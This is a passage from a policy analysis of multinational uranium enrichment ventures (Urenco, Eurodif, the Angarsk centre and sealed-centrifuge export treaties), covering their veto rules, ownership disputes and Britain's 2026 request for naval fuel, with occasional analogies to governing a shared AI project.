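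Britain and the Netherlands therefore supervise Urenco both as owners and as committee members, while Germany has only its committee seat and its national laws. This has not made Germany noticeably weaker on security matters. Hibbs and Rengifo found that private German shareholders had not challenged the governments' authority over centrifuge information. The British and Dutch shareholdings still helped protect the public interest, according to official Dutch advice printed in the government gazette while ministers were considering a sale (Staatscourant, 2017).

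The division is easier to maintain because the two bodies mostly deal with different questions. The committee can decide whether a foreign buyer is trustworthy without knowing whether a plant will make money. The questions overlap when a profitable customer is also a proliferation risk, and the committee then makes the final decision.

### Shared capability

Urenco gave its founders the ability to make nuclear fuel, though people often cite it as a way to give countries fuel without that ability. The partnership gave West Germany and the Netherlands, which had both promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, full access to centrifuge technology. The IAEA's experts wrote that through the late 1970s and the 1980s each of the three founding countries could design, develop and manufacture centrifuges, and could build and operate a plant.

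The treaty's controls fit this purpose, because the committee's votes on information and licences apply only to transfers outside the three countries. Among themselves, the partners set out to merge their research and license the results to one another for free. The veto limits who else can have the technology, while the founders' own restraint depends on their promises, on safeguards and on watching one another.

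Germany and the Netherlands already had centrifuge programmes before Urenco. Urenco gave them access to each other's designs and to Britain's, let them share costs, and gave them a larger market. It also gave Germany a way to enrich uranium that its neighbours would accept.

The technology has since moved into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns jointly with the French company Orano. ETC makes the centrifuges and delivers them sealed. According to a Dutch government paper for the Tweede Kamer, even Urenco's own plants in the three founding countries now receive them sealed, so the people who run a centrifuge hall don't normally learn how the machines work inside. The three countries have still kept the capability, because ETC has sites in all of them.

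An AI project on the same model would let every founding country help build advanced systems and give each a veto over sharing that ability with anyone else. A country that joined later as a customer would get only the services the founders unanimously agreed to sell.

### How well the favourable verdict holds up

The IAEA's experts concluded that Urenco had shown a multinational plant can work, and that separating political from business decisions had never disrupted the company's operations. They also thought that strong oversight, effective safeguards and a division of expertise between countries could make it extremely difficult for one partner to break away and use its plant for weapons.

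The praise for the management structure is well supported. Urenco has survived changes of government, a long slump in the enrichment market and Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power, and all three founders are still members. But the partners can run a business well without protecting their secrets well, and the worst known leak of centrifuge technology happened while the treaty was in force.

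The claim about breaking away depends on a later reorganisation. Urenco's founders intended to develop a single centrifuge together, but each had already spent heavily on its own design and did not want to give it up. In 1974 they agreed that each could continue separately. They also stopped splitting the investment in every plant equally, and instead had the host country pay two thirds, and later 90%. For much of its first two decades, Urenco was closer to a partnership of three national companies than to the integrated business that Article I describes.

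The partners did not bring everything under one management and divide the work until 1993. They then put plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany. This division of expertise was 12 years old when the experts praised it in 2005. Before 1993, a partner that left would have taken a complete centrifuge industry with it.

Even now, the division would do more to prevent a country from expanding its enrichment capacity than from misusing the capacity it has. The experts acknowledged that a government could leave the treaty, put a new national company in charge of its plant and keep the existing machines running. It would mainly struggle to make new centrifuges and rebuild a research programme, neither of which it would need to make a few bombs. At 5,360 SWU per bomb, even the treaty's initial capacity of 350,000 SWU could produce enough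 highly enriched uranium for about 65 bombs a year. International staff and inspectors would probably notice the attempt.

None of the three governments has tested this by leaving. They were allies with similar interests, and the experts thought the model suited partners that already had their own know-how. Urenco's record is therefore good evidence that such countries can run a sensitive business together for more than fifty years, but much weaker evidence of how the treaty would work if one of them wanted nuclear weapons.

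The committee's privacy is another reason for caution, because a low number of public disputes could mean that the three governments usually agree or that they settle their disagreements in private. In 2020, members of the Dutch party D66 asked ministers how often the governments had evaluated the treaty and amended it as a result. They also asked whether the minister would find it strange if the answer was never, given the demand for more openness and the changes in the world since 1971 (Tweede Kamer, 2020).

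## Disputes inside Urenco over exports, ownership and military use

The Joint Committee meets in private, so outsiders know about its disagreements mostly from cases that reached a parliament or the press. Three of these cases test the veto: a sale of reactor fuel to Brazil in the 1970s, a plan to sell the whole company in 2013, and Britain's request in June 2026 for help with submarine fuel.

### Fuel for Brazil

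In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight nuclear power stations, along with plants for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from used fuel. Brazil did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998. Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for the first of the German-built reactors.

Many Dutch politicians wanted stricter conditions on the export to Brazil than Britain or West Germany did. They worried mainly about the plutonium that Brazil could extract from the used fuel, and wanted it under international control. The Treaty of Almelo did not specify who would store any plutonium, but the export needed a unanimous vote, so the Dutch government could ask for more than the treaty required and delay the sale until it was satisfied. It consented in 1978, with a condition about international storage of the plutonium.

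The Dutch could delay the fuel, but they could not block the riskier parts of West Germany's deal with Brazil, which were a plutonium plant and an enrichment plant that would let Brazil make its own fuel. The treaty covers only gas centrifuges, and the enrichment plant used jet nozzles, which separate isotopes by blowing gas at high speed along a curved wall. Urenco's partners therefore had no vote on either plant.

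### The plan to sell the company

In April 2013 the British government announced it was going ahead with plans to sell some or all of its one-third stake in Urenco to help reduce the national debt. RWE and E.ON had wanted to sell their shares for more than a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made them more determined. In October 2013 Hibbs and Rengifo cited estimates that the company might be worth around $15 billion. Press reports named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

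The Dutch government was the reluctant partner. In 2012 it wanted to keep the existing owners, on security grounds. In May 2013 it agreed to sell its own third as well, and Dutch officials argued that the shares would fetch more if a buyer could get control of the company in one purchase. In return, the Dutch government wanted the three governments to keep rights that would override those of the new shareholders:

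- They would approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and could take away its voting rights.
- They could veto later share sales and would have to approve changes to the company's structure.
- They would oversee the hiring of directors, and could dismiss any who put non-proliferation, nuclear safety or the supply of fuel at risk.
- They would oversee new enrichment contracts and the disposal of radioactive waste.

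The other shareholders and some interested buyers told the Dutch that nobody would want the shares on those terms.

The Dutch could insist because any change in Urenco's owners needs the Joint Committee's unanimous approval, even if the buyer is from one of the three countries. Some of the rights on the list repeated powers the committee already had, but the power to dismiss directors went beyond them. The Dutch government apparently doubted that the treaty alone would be enough once Urenco belonged to owners with no ties to the three countries.

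Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would add little risk. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) owned the centrifuge designs, and a separate committee of four governments, the original three and France, controlled access to them. Shareholders had no seat on that committee. A buyer that wanted an enrichment plant in its own country would also have needed all three founders to agree. Hibbs and Rengifo did worry that foreign shareholders might press the Joint Committee to relax its oversight, though they quoted a European enrichment expert who predicted that "the Netherlands would say no" if a shareholder tried to influence a security decision. They suggested a new agreement setting out the governments' duties in more detail.

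The owners never sold their shares. *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to parliament, lists the same shareholders with the same shares as in 2013. The Dutch conditions may have helped to stop the sale, but a disappointing price or a change of policy could also have stopped it.

### Britain asks for help with submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to support an effort to "re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes". The reactors power the Royal Navy's submarines and run on weapons-grade uranium.

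According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Britain produced highly enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at Capenhurst until 1962, and has since relied on the United States for it under a 1958 defence agreement. The American supply now looks less certain. The United States ended all production of highly enriched uranium in 1992, has no plant that can make more, and has fuelled its own navy since the 1990s with material it no longer needed for weapons. It has hired the contractor BWXT to build a pilot enrichment plant.

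The British government first announced its plan in November 2024. In the UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), a written ministerial statement, the government promised to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with Britain's voluntary 1995 moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. The UK Government's *Civil nuclear fuel use* (2026), a policy paper from February, set an upper limit of 20% enrichment for fuel in British civil reactors. A British plant that enriched uranium beyond that limit would therefore have no civil reactor in Britain to supply.

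### Why the treaty does not forbid it

Britain could try to make the fuel in Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst or build a separate military plant.

Using Capenhurst for military production would probably be legal, because Article VI(2) bars Urenco's companies from making weapons-grade uranium for explosives but not for other uses. The treaty's opening words fit this reading, since they refer to enriched uranium "for purposes other than the manufacture of nuclear weapons" and not to peaceful purposes. Article VII requires safeguards at the plant, but Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, accepts IAEA inspection voluntarily. The International Panel on Fissile Materials concludes that Britain could lawfully withdraw military material from inspection. The panel thinks the company's structure is the bigger obstacle, because the partners founded Urenco for commercial work and would be unlikely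 to approve military production.

The panel considers a separate plant more practical. The treaties restrict this surprisingly little:

| Provision | What it restricts | Effect on a separate British military plant |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Article II(5)(d) | Sending information, equipment or material outside the three countries | None, because the plant would be in Britain |
| Almelo, Article III(1)(a) | Commercial use of centrifuges outside the partnership | None, because the plant would not be commercial |
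| Almelo, Article VI(1) | Helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them | None, because Britain already has them |
| Almelo, Article VI(2) | Weapons-grade uranium for weapons from the joint companies | None, because Urenco would not own the plant |
| Almelo, Article IV(2) | Using the partners' information for anything but the collaboration, unless they agree | Possibly a real limit |
| Treaty of Cardiff (2005), which governs ETC | Commercial use outside the partnership, and weapons work in France or in states without nuclear weapons | No ban, but its guarantee of centrifuge supply would not apply |

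On the panel's reading, the Treaty of Almelo alone would not stop Britain from using the technology for nuclear weapons outside Urenco; the obstacle would be Britain's own moratorium.

The panel does not discuss Article IV(2), the best argument on the other side. Article I in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) describes the collaboration as joint companies working on a commercial basis, and a naval fuel plant outside Urenco doesn't fit that description. On that reading, Britain would need its partners' agreement to use anything it had learned from them.

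This argument has two weaknesses. Article IV(2) covers information, and a government that buys sealed centrifuges might receive very little. The ban also does not apply if the partners have agreed otherwise, and the Dutch government's account of the founding suggests they did.

### The Dutch letter

Berendsen wrote to the Dutch parliament on the day of Urenco's announcement. According to the letter, Britain reserved the possibility of using Urenco's technology for national defence when the partners founded the company, so Urenco is obliged to cooperate, and its involvement is compatible with international law. Berendsen added that the British plan contributes to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies, but declined to comment further on Britain's nuclear defence programme. According to an accompanying memo, the government could not publish more details because of the subject.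 The government gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials finds only that the treaty leaves Britain free to build a military plant, whereas Berendsen wrote in the letter that Urenco has a duty to help. Berendsen did not cite a document for the reservation, and the panel could not tell whether anyone had recorded it at the time. None of the treaty's seventeen articles expressly grants it.

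Article III(1)(b), the founders' assurance of supply, comes closest to such a duty, and it does not exclude supplying a navy. But ordering enriched uranium from Urenco's plant is different from asking for help to build someone else's plant. If the Dutch reading rests on a private understanding from 1970, the published treaty left out part of the bargain, and members of parliament who relied on the text could not have known what their country had accepted.

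### The vote that remains

Britain's partners still have some power over the project because they part-own the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges. Urenco and Orano each own half of it. Britain would struggle to do without ETC, since the 1993 reorganisation put centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that the Netherlands, Germany or France could tell its representatives to vote against supplying a military plant.

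France could probably do this most easily, through Orano's half. The Netherlands or Germany would have to work through Urenco's board, where no shareholder group has a majority, so a country objecting alone might need support from others. Such a vote would formally be a company matter, and the public might never hear of it.

None of the three looks likely to object. The Dutch government has in effect already approved. France's only enrichment plant uses ETC's centrifuges and supplies fuel for French naval reactors, though that fuel is low-enriched. The panel therefore expects the British project to go ahead.

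It also expects trouble for efforts to limit bomb material. France and Russia still enrich uranium for their navies, but neither needs weapons-grade uranium for this. Britain does, so it would have to show that none of the new material went into warheads. A single cascade of the size Urenco is now building could make enough uranium for about 16 bombs a year. The same material can be used in a submarine or a bomb, and only Britain's own accounting, or inspections it chose to accept, would show where the material went.

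### Germany's silence and its €4 billion

The German government had made no public statement about the British request by July 2026. The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggested that the government might still be deciding, or might prefer to avoid a public debate. Germany also faced less pressure to comment than the Dutch government, because two private companies held the German shares.

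On 12 November, Nieuws.nl cited a report in the newspaper Welt that the German government wanted to buy RWE's and E.ON's shares in Urenco for €4 billion, which would value the whole company at about €12 billion. The next day, taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reported that the Süddeutsche Zeitung had also reported the plan, and that the government and both companies had declined to comment.

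*Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a report in the business newspaper Handelsblatt, which cited government sources, that the German government had quickly agreed to take over shares in Urenco. The plan came to light when an unexpected €4 billion for buying and holding shares in energy companies appeared in negotiations over the 2027 budget. Britain, which had been trying to sell its own Urenco shares thirteen years earlier, had reportedly asked Germany to make sure that the company stayed under European control. Americans had also shown interest in buying shares.

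Any of the three governments could already have vetoed an American buyer. But a veto would not have made RWE and E.ON willing owners, and openly refusing the United States would have harmed diplomatic relations. A German state purchase avoids both problems. It also fits the treaty, since Article I(3) already entitles Germany to an equal part in the business.

The purchase would also give Germany's government a say in Urenco as a shareholder, and through Urenco some influence over ETC. If Handelsblatt's sources are right, the government is unlikely to use that influence against Britain, because it would be buying the shares partly at Britain's request. This is an inference from anonymous sources, and Germany has not publicly said whether it accepts the military work.

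The reports started the public argument that the government had avoided. Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, collected objections from anti-nuclear groups, environmental associations and politicians of the Left and the Greens. Matthias Eickhoff, a campaigner from the region around Urenco's German plant, accused the government of joining the nuclear arms race directly or indirectly. Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, was stunned by the reports and criticised backing Urenco's turn from energy towards military use. Neubaur also heads the state's nuclear regulator, but the state has no seat on the Joint Committee. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat who works on foreign and defence policy, welcomed the plan, according to *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026).

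### Where unanimity stops

The veto lets the founders block exports and owners they don't want. A British plant for the British navy involves neither exports nor a new owner, so the committee has no vote on it.

In such a case, the unanimity rule protects the member that the others might want to stop. Disagreement over an export blocks the export. But if the Netherlands or Germany wanted the committee to interpret the treaty against Britain's plan, Britain could vote against that interpretation. An amendment would need Britain's written acceptance, and Britain could refuse arbitration on security grounds.

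Countries that founded a joint AI project on Urenco's terms could not stop a founder from using the shared technology in its own armed forces. To be able to do so, they would have to make such use subject to a vote from the start. The member with the most advanced military programme would lose the most from that rule. In 1970 that member was Britain, the only one of Urenco's three founding countries with nuclear weapons, and the treaty restricts its military work far less than that of its partners.

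## Ownership without technology at Eurodif and Angarsk

France and Russia offered their foreign partners much less than Urenco's founders gave one another. Eurodif's foreign partners helped pay for the plant but never learned how it worked. Angarsk's paid almost nothing, because the company they joined didn't own a plant.

### A French plant with foreign money

Eurodif began in 1973 as a joint venture to build one large enrichment plant in France. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the partners were Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. They would share the cost and buy all their enrichment from the plant, and France would run it.

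The shareholdings changed over time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* reproduces an early breakdown in which France held 28%, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian. Iran therefore held 10% indirectly, and France held 43% in total.

Iran also had the right to buy 10% of the plant's output. Eurodif later sold about 8 million SWU of enrichment a year, so Iran's portion would have been about 800,000 SWU, enough for five or six large reactors. In 1975 the partners set up a sister company, Coredif, to study whether to build a second plant of the same type. Iran took 20% of Coredif directly and about 5% more through Eurodif.

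Eurodif had no equivalent of the Treaty of Almelo, and only French law governed its operations. A partner that disagreed with France could vote its shares or go to a French court. According to Arms Control Today, the partners also knew nothing about the technology, so they could not easily judge whether the company should invest in a better one.

The technology was gaseous diffusion. Pumps push uranium hexafluoride through barriers with microscopic pores, and the molecules containing uranium-235 get through slightly more often because they are lighter and move faster. They weigh 349 atomic mass units, against 352 for those containing uranium-238. The best possible gain from one stage is the square root of the ratio between the two weights:

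√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

Each stage can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Between tails at 0.3% and reactor fuel at 4%, that ratio rises about fourteenfold, which takes more than 600 stages in a row even in theory. A working plant needs well over a thousand.

This made the secret easy to keep. The barriers are the hardest part to make, and a shareholder that receives cylinders of enriched uranium learns nothing about them. The foreign partners did not help operate the plant. Eurodif did not develop enrichment technology, so its owners had no research results to claim. A partner that obtained the design would still have needed an enormous building and a huge supply of electricity, and could hardly have hidden either.

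The IAEA's 2005 expert group praised Eurodif for limiting every proliferation risk the group considered, including breakout and the spread of technology. The breakout risk was low mostly because the plant was in France, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 and had no need to seize a fuel plant. Eurodif protected its own enrichment technology well, but it could not stop a partner from getting such technology elsewhere, as Iran later did.

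### Iran's loan and the fuel that never came

In 1974 the shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif plant. Iran also paid $180 million in 1977 for enrichment it expected to need later. The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, and the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

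Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, and the French demanded compensation for the enrichment that the shah had ordered and the new government had cancelled. Iran held 40% of Sofidif, but according to the law report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), Sofidif and Eurodif sued Iran for damages and had a court freeze the money that France owed it on the loan.

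In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal lifted the freeze. vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* explains that the judges held that creditors could seize a foreign state's assets only if the state had set them aside for purely commercial use. The loan had paid for a commercial plant, but once France repaid it, the money would be ordinary public funds. Eurodif and Sofidif appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, and won.

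The governments made slow progress towards a settlement. In late 1986 they agreed to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, and France agreed to repay $330 million. Iran's parliament ratified the agreement in May 1987, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*. MEES's *Optimism Expressed on Settlement of Iran's Eurodif Loan* (1989) reported that by autumn 1989 officials had agreed to meet monthly, alternating between Paris and Tehran.

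France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French companies received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. The interest was roughly 3% a year. American consumer prices were by then more than two and a half times their 1974 level, so in real terms Iran got back much less than it had lent.

Iran also kept its stake in Sofidif. By this time it wanted nuclear power again and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never supplied Iran with any fuel.

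According to an apparently official French text reposted on the website Akhbarboom, the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif's role was to sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and collect its share of the dividends. If the text is accurate, Iran gave up its claim to the fuel in the settlement, so the expiry date of the old contract no longer mattered.

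Iran's government cites the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and uses it to argue for making its own fuel. In the French account, Iran cancelled the deal, stopped paying, and asked for the uranium after its contract had expired.

The French account is stronger on the contract. Iran had spent years refusing the fuel it later demanded, and it had no operating power stations that needed it. But Iran's experience still shows a weakness in the arrangement. Iran remained a part-owner of the plant throughout the dispute, yet its shares did not entitle it to any fuel once the supply contract had ended. France controlled the plant, the exports and the courts that heard the case.

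### Russia's offer to Iran, and then to everyone

In November 2005 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, went to Tehran to propose a jointly owned enrichment venture on Russian soil. Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk* traces the Angarsk centre to this offer. Russia would have enriched Iranian uranium and turned it into fuel for Iran's power stations. Days before the two governments were due to discuss the proposal in January 2006, Iran announced that it would restart its own enrichment work. *Arms Control Today* suggested that Iran was reluctant because it remembered Eurodif.

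President Putin then offered other countries a broader version when he proposed a network of international fuel centres on 25 January 2006. Russia chose Angarsk for the first. It is the only one of Russia's four enrichment plants outside a closed city, and it never had a military role, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Its capacity of 2.6 million SWU a year could supply about 18 large reactors.

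Russia and Kazakhstan signed the agreement to found the International Uranium Enrichment Centre on 10 May 2007. The agreement, printed in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Об утверждении Соглашения между Правительством Республики Казахстан и Правительством Российской Федерации* (2007), provides for the Centre to be a joint-stock company under Russian law. The Centre's main task is to guarantee its members access to enrichment capacity at the Angarsk plant.

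Under Article 9, Russia will not transfer enrichment technology, equipment, instruments, materials or designs, in whole or in part, to Kazakhstan, to later member states, to their companies and citizens, or even to the centre itself. Members' representatives can visit the site, but only under Russian law.

The ban also had commercial value for Russia. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, wanted to sell finished nuclear fuel as well as raw uranium. In the cable *Kazakhstan Signs Agreement on Creation of International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2007), the US Embassy in Astana observed that the ban followed non-proliferation standards and also kept Kazatomprom from becoming a direct competitor in enrichment.

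Two more countries joined later:

| Shareholder | Stake | How it joined |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 90% at first, 80% after Ukraine joined | Founder, through the state company Tenex |
| Kazakhstan | 10% | Founder, through Kazatomprom |
| Ukraine | 10% | Registered on 5 October 2010 |
| Armenia | 10% planned | Signed an agreement in February 2008 and was a member by 2015 |

The figures for Ukraine come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). If Armenia's planned 10% came from Russia's share, Russia has 70%.

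A new member must comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its government must conclude an agreement with both Russia and Kazakhstan. The member may use the uranium it takes out of Russia only for power-station fuel. Article 10 also bars any military use, a stricter rule than the Treaty of Almelo's, under which Britain can argue that submarine fuel is allowed.

It is less clear whether members must give up enrichment at home. Loukianova reports that the centre's charter requires it and that the early members had agreed. But under the intergovernmental agreement, the centre is meant "mainly" for companies from states that are not developing enrichment on their own territory.

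The IAEA has a limited role. Russia put the Angarsk plant on the list of sites that the agency may inspect, and it keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium there that the agency can draw on. An IAEA representative can attend the joint commission that Russia and Kazakhstan set up, but has no vote. The commission can only make recommendations, by consensus, whereas Urenco's Joint Committee can issue binding directives. The agreement between Russia and Kazakhstan doesn't provide for arbitration, so they have to negotiate any disputes about it.

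Negotiations over IAEA inspections were slow. According to Loukianova, Russia wanted the agency to monitor the uranium without learning about the centrifuges, and in late 2008 it was still unclear who would pay. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* confirms that the site eventually came under IAEA safeguards.

### What a shareholder gets for its money

Ukraine paid 2.6 million roubles, less than $90,000 at the time, for its 10% stake in the Angarsk centre. Iran had lent $1 billion to help build Eurodif, where its indirect stake was also 10%.

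The price was probably so low because the centre started without a plant of its own. *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (Ruchkin, 2007) explained that the centre would place orders with the existing Angarsk plant, which the Russian state owned. The centre might later acquire some of that plant's capacity, or its shareholders might pay for new cascades. Russia would keep the know-how in either case.

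Members are entitled to dividends, a role in managing the centre and information about its business. They still have to pay for any enrichment they order. The founding agreement guarantees access only to enrichment capacity, although the World Nuclear Association describes the benefit as guaranteed access to enrichment technology.

Members also get priority. The head of Tenex told American diplomats in 2007 that shareholders would be first in line for supplies, though customers would not have to buy shares, according to the US Embassy in Moscow's *Angarsk International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2007). Russian experts assured the same diplomats that Angarsk had plenty of spare capacity, in which case priority would be worth little.

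Kazakhstan's other enrichment venture with Russia shows that a single share can secure access. Kazatomprom owned half of the Uranium Enrichment Center, a separate company that used capacity at Novouralsk in the Urals. In 2020 it sold all but one of its shares to the Russian company TVEL for €90 million, keeping the last to preserve its contractual right to enrichment services. Kazakhstan remained an active member of the Angarsk centre, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020).

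### Ukraine's stake after 2014 and 2022

When Russia presented the centre to other governments, it said that a country that kept its non-proliferation commitments must be sure of receiving the guaranteed services "whatever the turn of events" (IAEA, *Establishment, Structure and Operation of the International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, 2007). Russia's war against Ukraine severely tested this promise.

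Ukraine had signed a supply contract with the centre, and its Russian-made fuel was to contain uranium enriched there, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *New Uranium Conversion/Enrichment and Nuclear Fuel Plant Projects*. Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015) still listed Ukraine as a member of the centre after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia also remained Ukraine's main source of nuclear fuel, though it is unclear how much of this fuel used uranium from the centre.

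The full-scale invasion of February 2022 ended the relationship in practice. In June, Ukraine signed an agreement with the American company Westinghouse to make fuel for all its reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Ukraine*. In August, its government terminated the 1993 agreement on nuclear power cooperation with Russia, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector*. On 5 February 2023, Ukraine imposed sanctions on the Angarsk centre that last until 2073, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*.

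Ukraine now buys its enrichment from Urenco. The state nuclear company Energoatom (2023) announced a contract that runs until 2035 and can be extended to 2043. In June 2026 the British government confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee to support two years of deliveries, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026).

Ukraine does not appear to have sold its 10% or formally left the centre. In October 2026 the World Nuclear Association reported that the centre still listed Ukraine as a participant, alongside Russia, Kazakhstan and Armenia. So Ukraine is nominally a part-owner of a company on which it has imposed fifty-year sanctions.

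The centre has not attracted the membership Russia hoped for. Russia planned to reduce its stake to 51%, and in 2007 the head of Tenex named South Korea, Finland and Japan as possible partners. Uzbekistan declined an invitation to join. The four member countries in 2026 are the same as in 2015. The founding agreement renews every ten years, and unless Russia or Kazakhstan gave notice by August 2026, it will continue until 2037.

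### A share in the plant and a hold on the supply

The foreign partners in both ventures are at the bottom of the IAEA group's scale of access to technology. They are somewhere in the middle of its scale of involvement, because they have shares and some part in management but no role in designing, building or operating the plant. Eurodif's partners were more involved than Angarsk's, because they financed the plant itself and had a claim on its output.

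The host gives up very little in return for its partners' restraint. It keeps the plant, the trained staff and the secrets, and nothing can leave without its export licence. Being owed $1 billion by France did not help Iran much either, because French companies used the French courts to freeze the money.

Ownership without access to the technology can still make sense for friendly countries. Belgium, Italy and Spain got a share of a large plant without having to develop the technology, and had no comparable quarrel with France. Kazakhstan can have its uranium enriched in Russia without building a plant that would struggle to compete.

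Neither host cut off a customer that was paying and wanted its fuel. Iran cancelled its own contract, and Ukraine turned to other suppliers after Russia invaded it. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that hosts abuse their position, but better evidence that a shareholding gives little protection once relations break down. Ukraine's stake at Angarsk did not help it replace Russian fuel, which it could do because Westinghouse and Urenco were able to supply it.

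A government worried about its supply would therefore do better to arrange a second supplier and stockpile fuel on its own territory than to buy more shares. A state that invests in a foreign AI company without receiving the model weights could also contract with a second provider in advance, but it could not stockpile a hosted service.

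## Sealed centrifuges and the 2011 export rules

Eurodif and Angarsk withheld their technology from foreign partners by keeping the plant in the owner's country. In a black-box transfer, the supplier builds a plant in the customer's country but withholds the knowledge needed to copy it. The customer receives sealed centrifuges and a licence to run them, while the supplier keeps the designs, the centrifuge factory and the engineers who know how the machines work.

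Urenco's plant in New Mexico and the French plant that replaced Eurodif's both use centrifuges from such transfers. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters made the same approach their general rule for selling enrichment plants.

### From the factory to the enrichment hall

The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) makes the centrifuges. The Dutch government explained the procedure to parliament in *Toelichtende Nota* (2011), a note about a plant that Orano, then called Areva, planned to build at Eagle Rock in Idaho:

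1. The governments that control the technology conclude a treaty with the host country. Once it is in force, their committee can vote to release the classified information that the host's regulator needs to license the plant. The vote has to be unanimous.
2. ETC makes the centrifuges in Almelo and ships them as finished machines. The know-how for making them stays behind.
3. ETC technicians supervise the installation.
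4. The owner runs the plant under a licence that covers only the use of the technology.
5. ETC receives operating data from the plant, which it needs to keep the machines running safely and efficiently.

The treaty for the Idaho project, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), defines classified information to include whatever is built into a centrifuge or its parts, so even a sealed machine counts as secret. To see any of this information, a person needs a security clearance from their own government and approval from either the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission or its European counterpart. The plant's owner builds up its own knowledge of how to construct and run the plant, which the treaty calls "Operations Technology" and protects along with ETC's designs.

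A failed centrifuge is sensitive because it can reveal how the machine works and why it broke. ETC staff give technical support at the plant, but the treaty does not specify whether they should repair a failed machine, scrap it or leave it in place. Under the treaty, the United States may send centrifuges that came from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands only to those three countries, and centrifuges that came from France only to France.

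### Screening the operating data

American law limited who could see the data from the machines. It classes data about producing enriched uranium as "Restricted Data", which the government can't normally give to foreigners without a formal nuclear cooperation agreement. The maker of a Dutch-built centrifuge in Idaho would therefore not have been allowed to see the data it generated. The European governments argued that the data would come entirely from the use of ETC's technology and that ETC would learn nothing new from it.

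The treaty contains a procedure for checking that claim. ETC and the plant's owner write a Technology Guide listing the data they expect, including normal readings, extreme readings, known faults and signs of a failed centrifuge. They support it with records from other plants. An American citizen who works for the plant and has the regulator's approval compares the data with the guide before any of it goes to European staff. The regulator also audits a random sample every year or at another interval.

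If a reading falls outside the guide, the plant holds it back and the US government assesses it. American officials can ask the Europeans to show that they already knew of such cases, but can't disclose the reading. If the Europeans don't show this, ETC does not get the data. The treaty states that the screening has limits, because ETC's support staff work inside the plant.

### The Washington, Cardiff and Paris treaties

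Three treaties govern the sealed plants in the United States and France.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | What it made possible | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | July 1992 | February 1995 | Urenco's plant in New Mexico | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, with the US regulator |
| Cardiff | July 2005 | July 2006 | Areva's half of ETC, and ETC centrifuges for France | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France |
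| Paris | February 2011 | January 2012 | More American plants owned by Urenco or Areva | The four Cardiff governments, with the US regulator |

Before the first of these treaties, an interim agreement of April 1990 let Urenco send the United States the classified information it needed to get an American licence. The agreement is printed in the Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1990). The documents went first to the regulator. The governments hoped to conclude a full treaty within a year, but took more than two.

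The full treaty then allowed the transfer of the centrifuges themselves. Its text, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), limits the United States to peaceful, non-explosive uses of the technology, the plant and the uranium it produces, which is stricter than the Treaty of Almelo. Urenco's New Mexico plant still operates under the Treaty of Washington. At Urenco's request, the governments excluded the plant from the Treaty of Paris, because changing treaties would have caused legal uncertainty and large financial losses.

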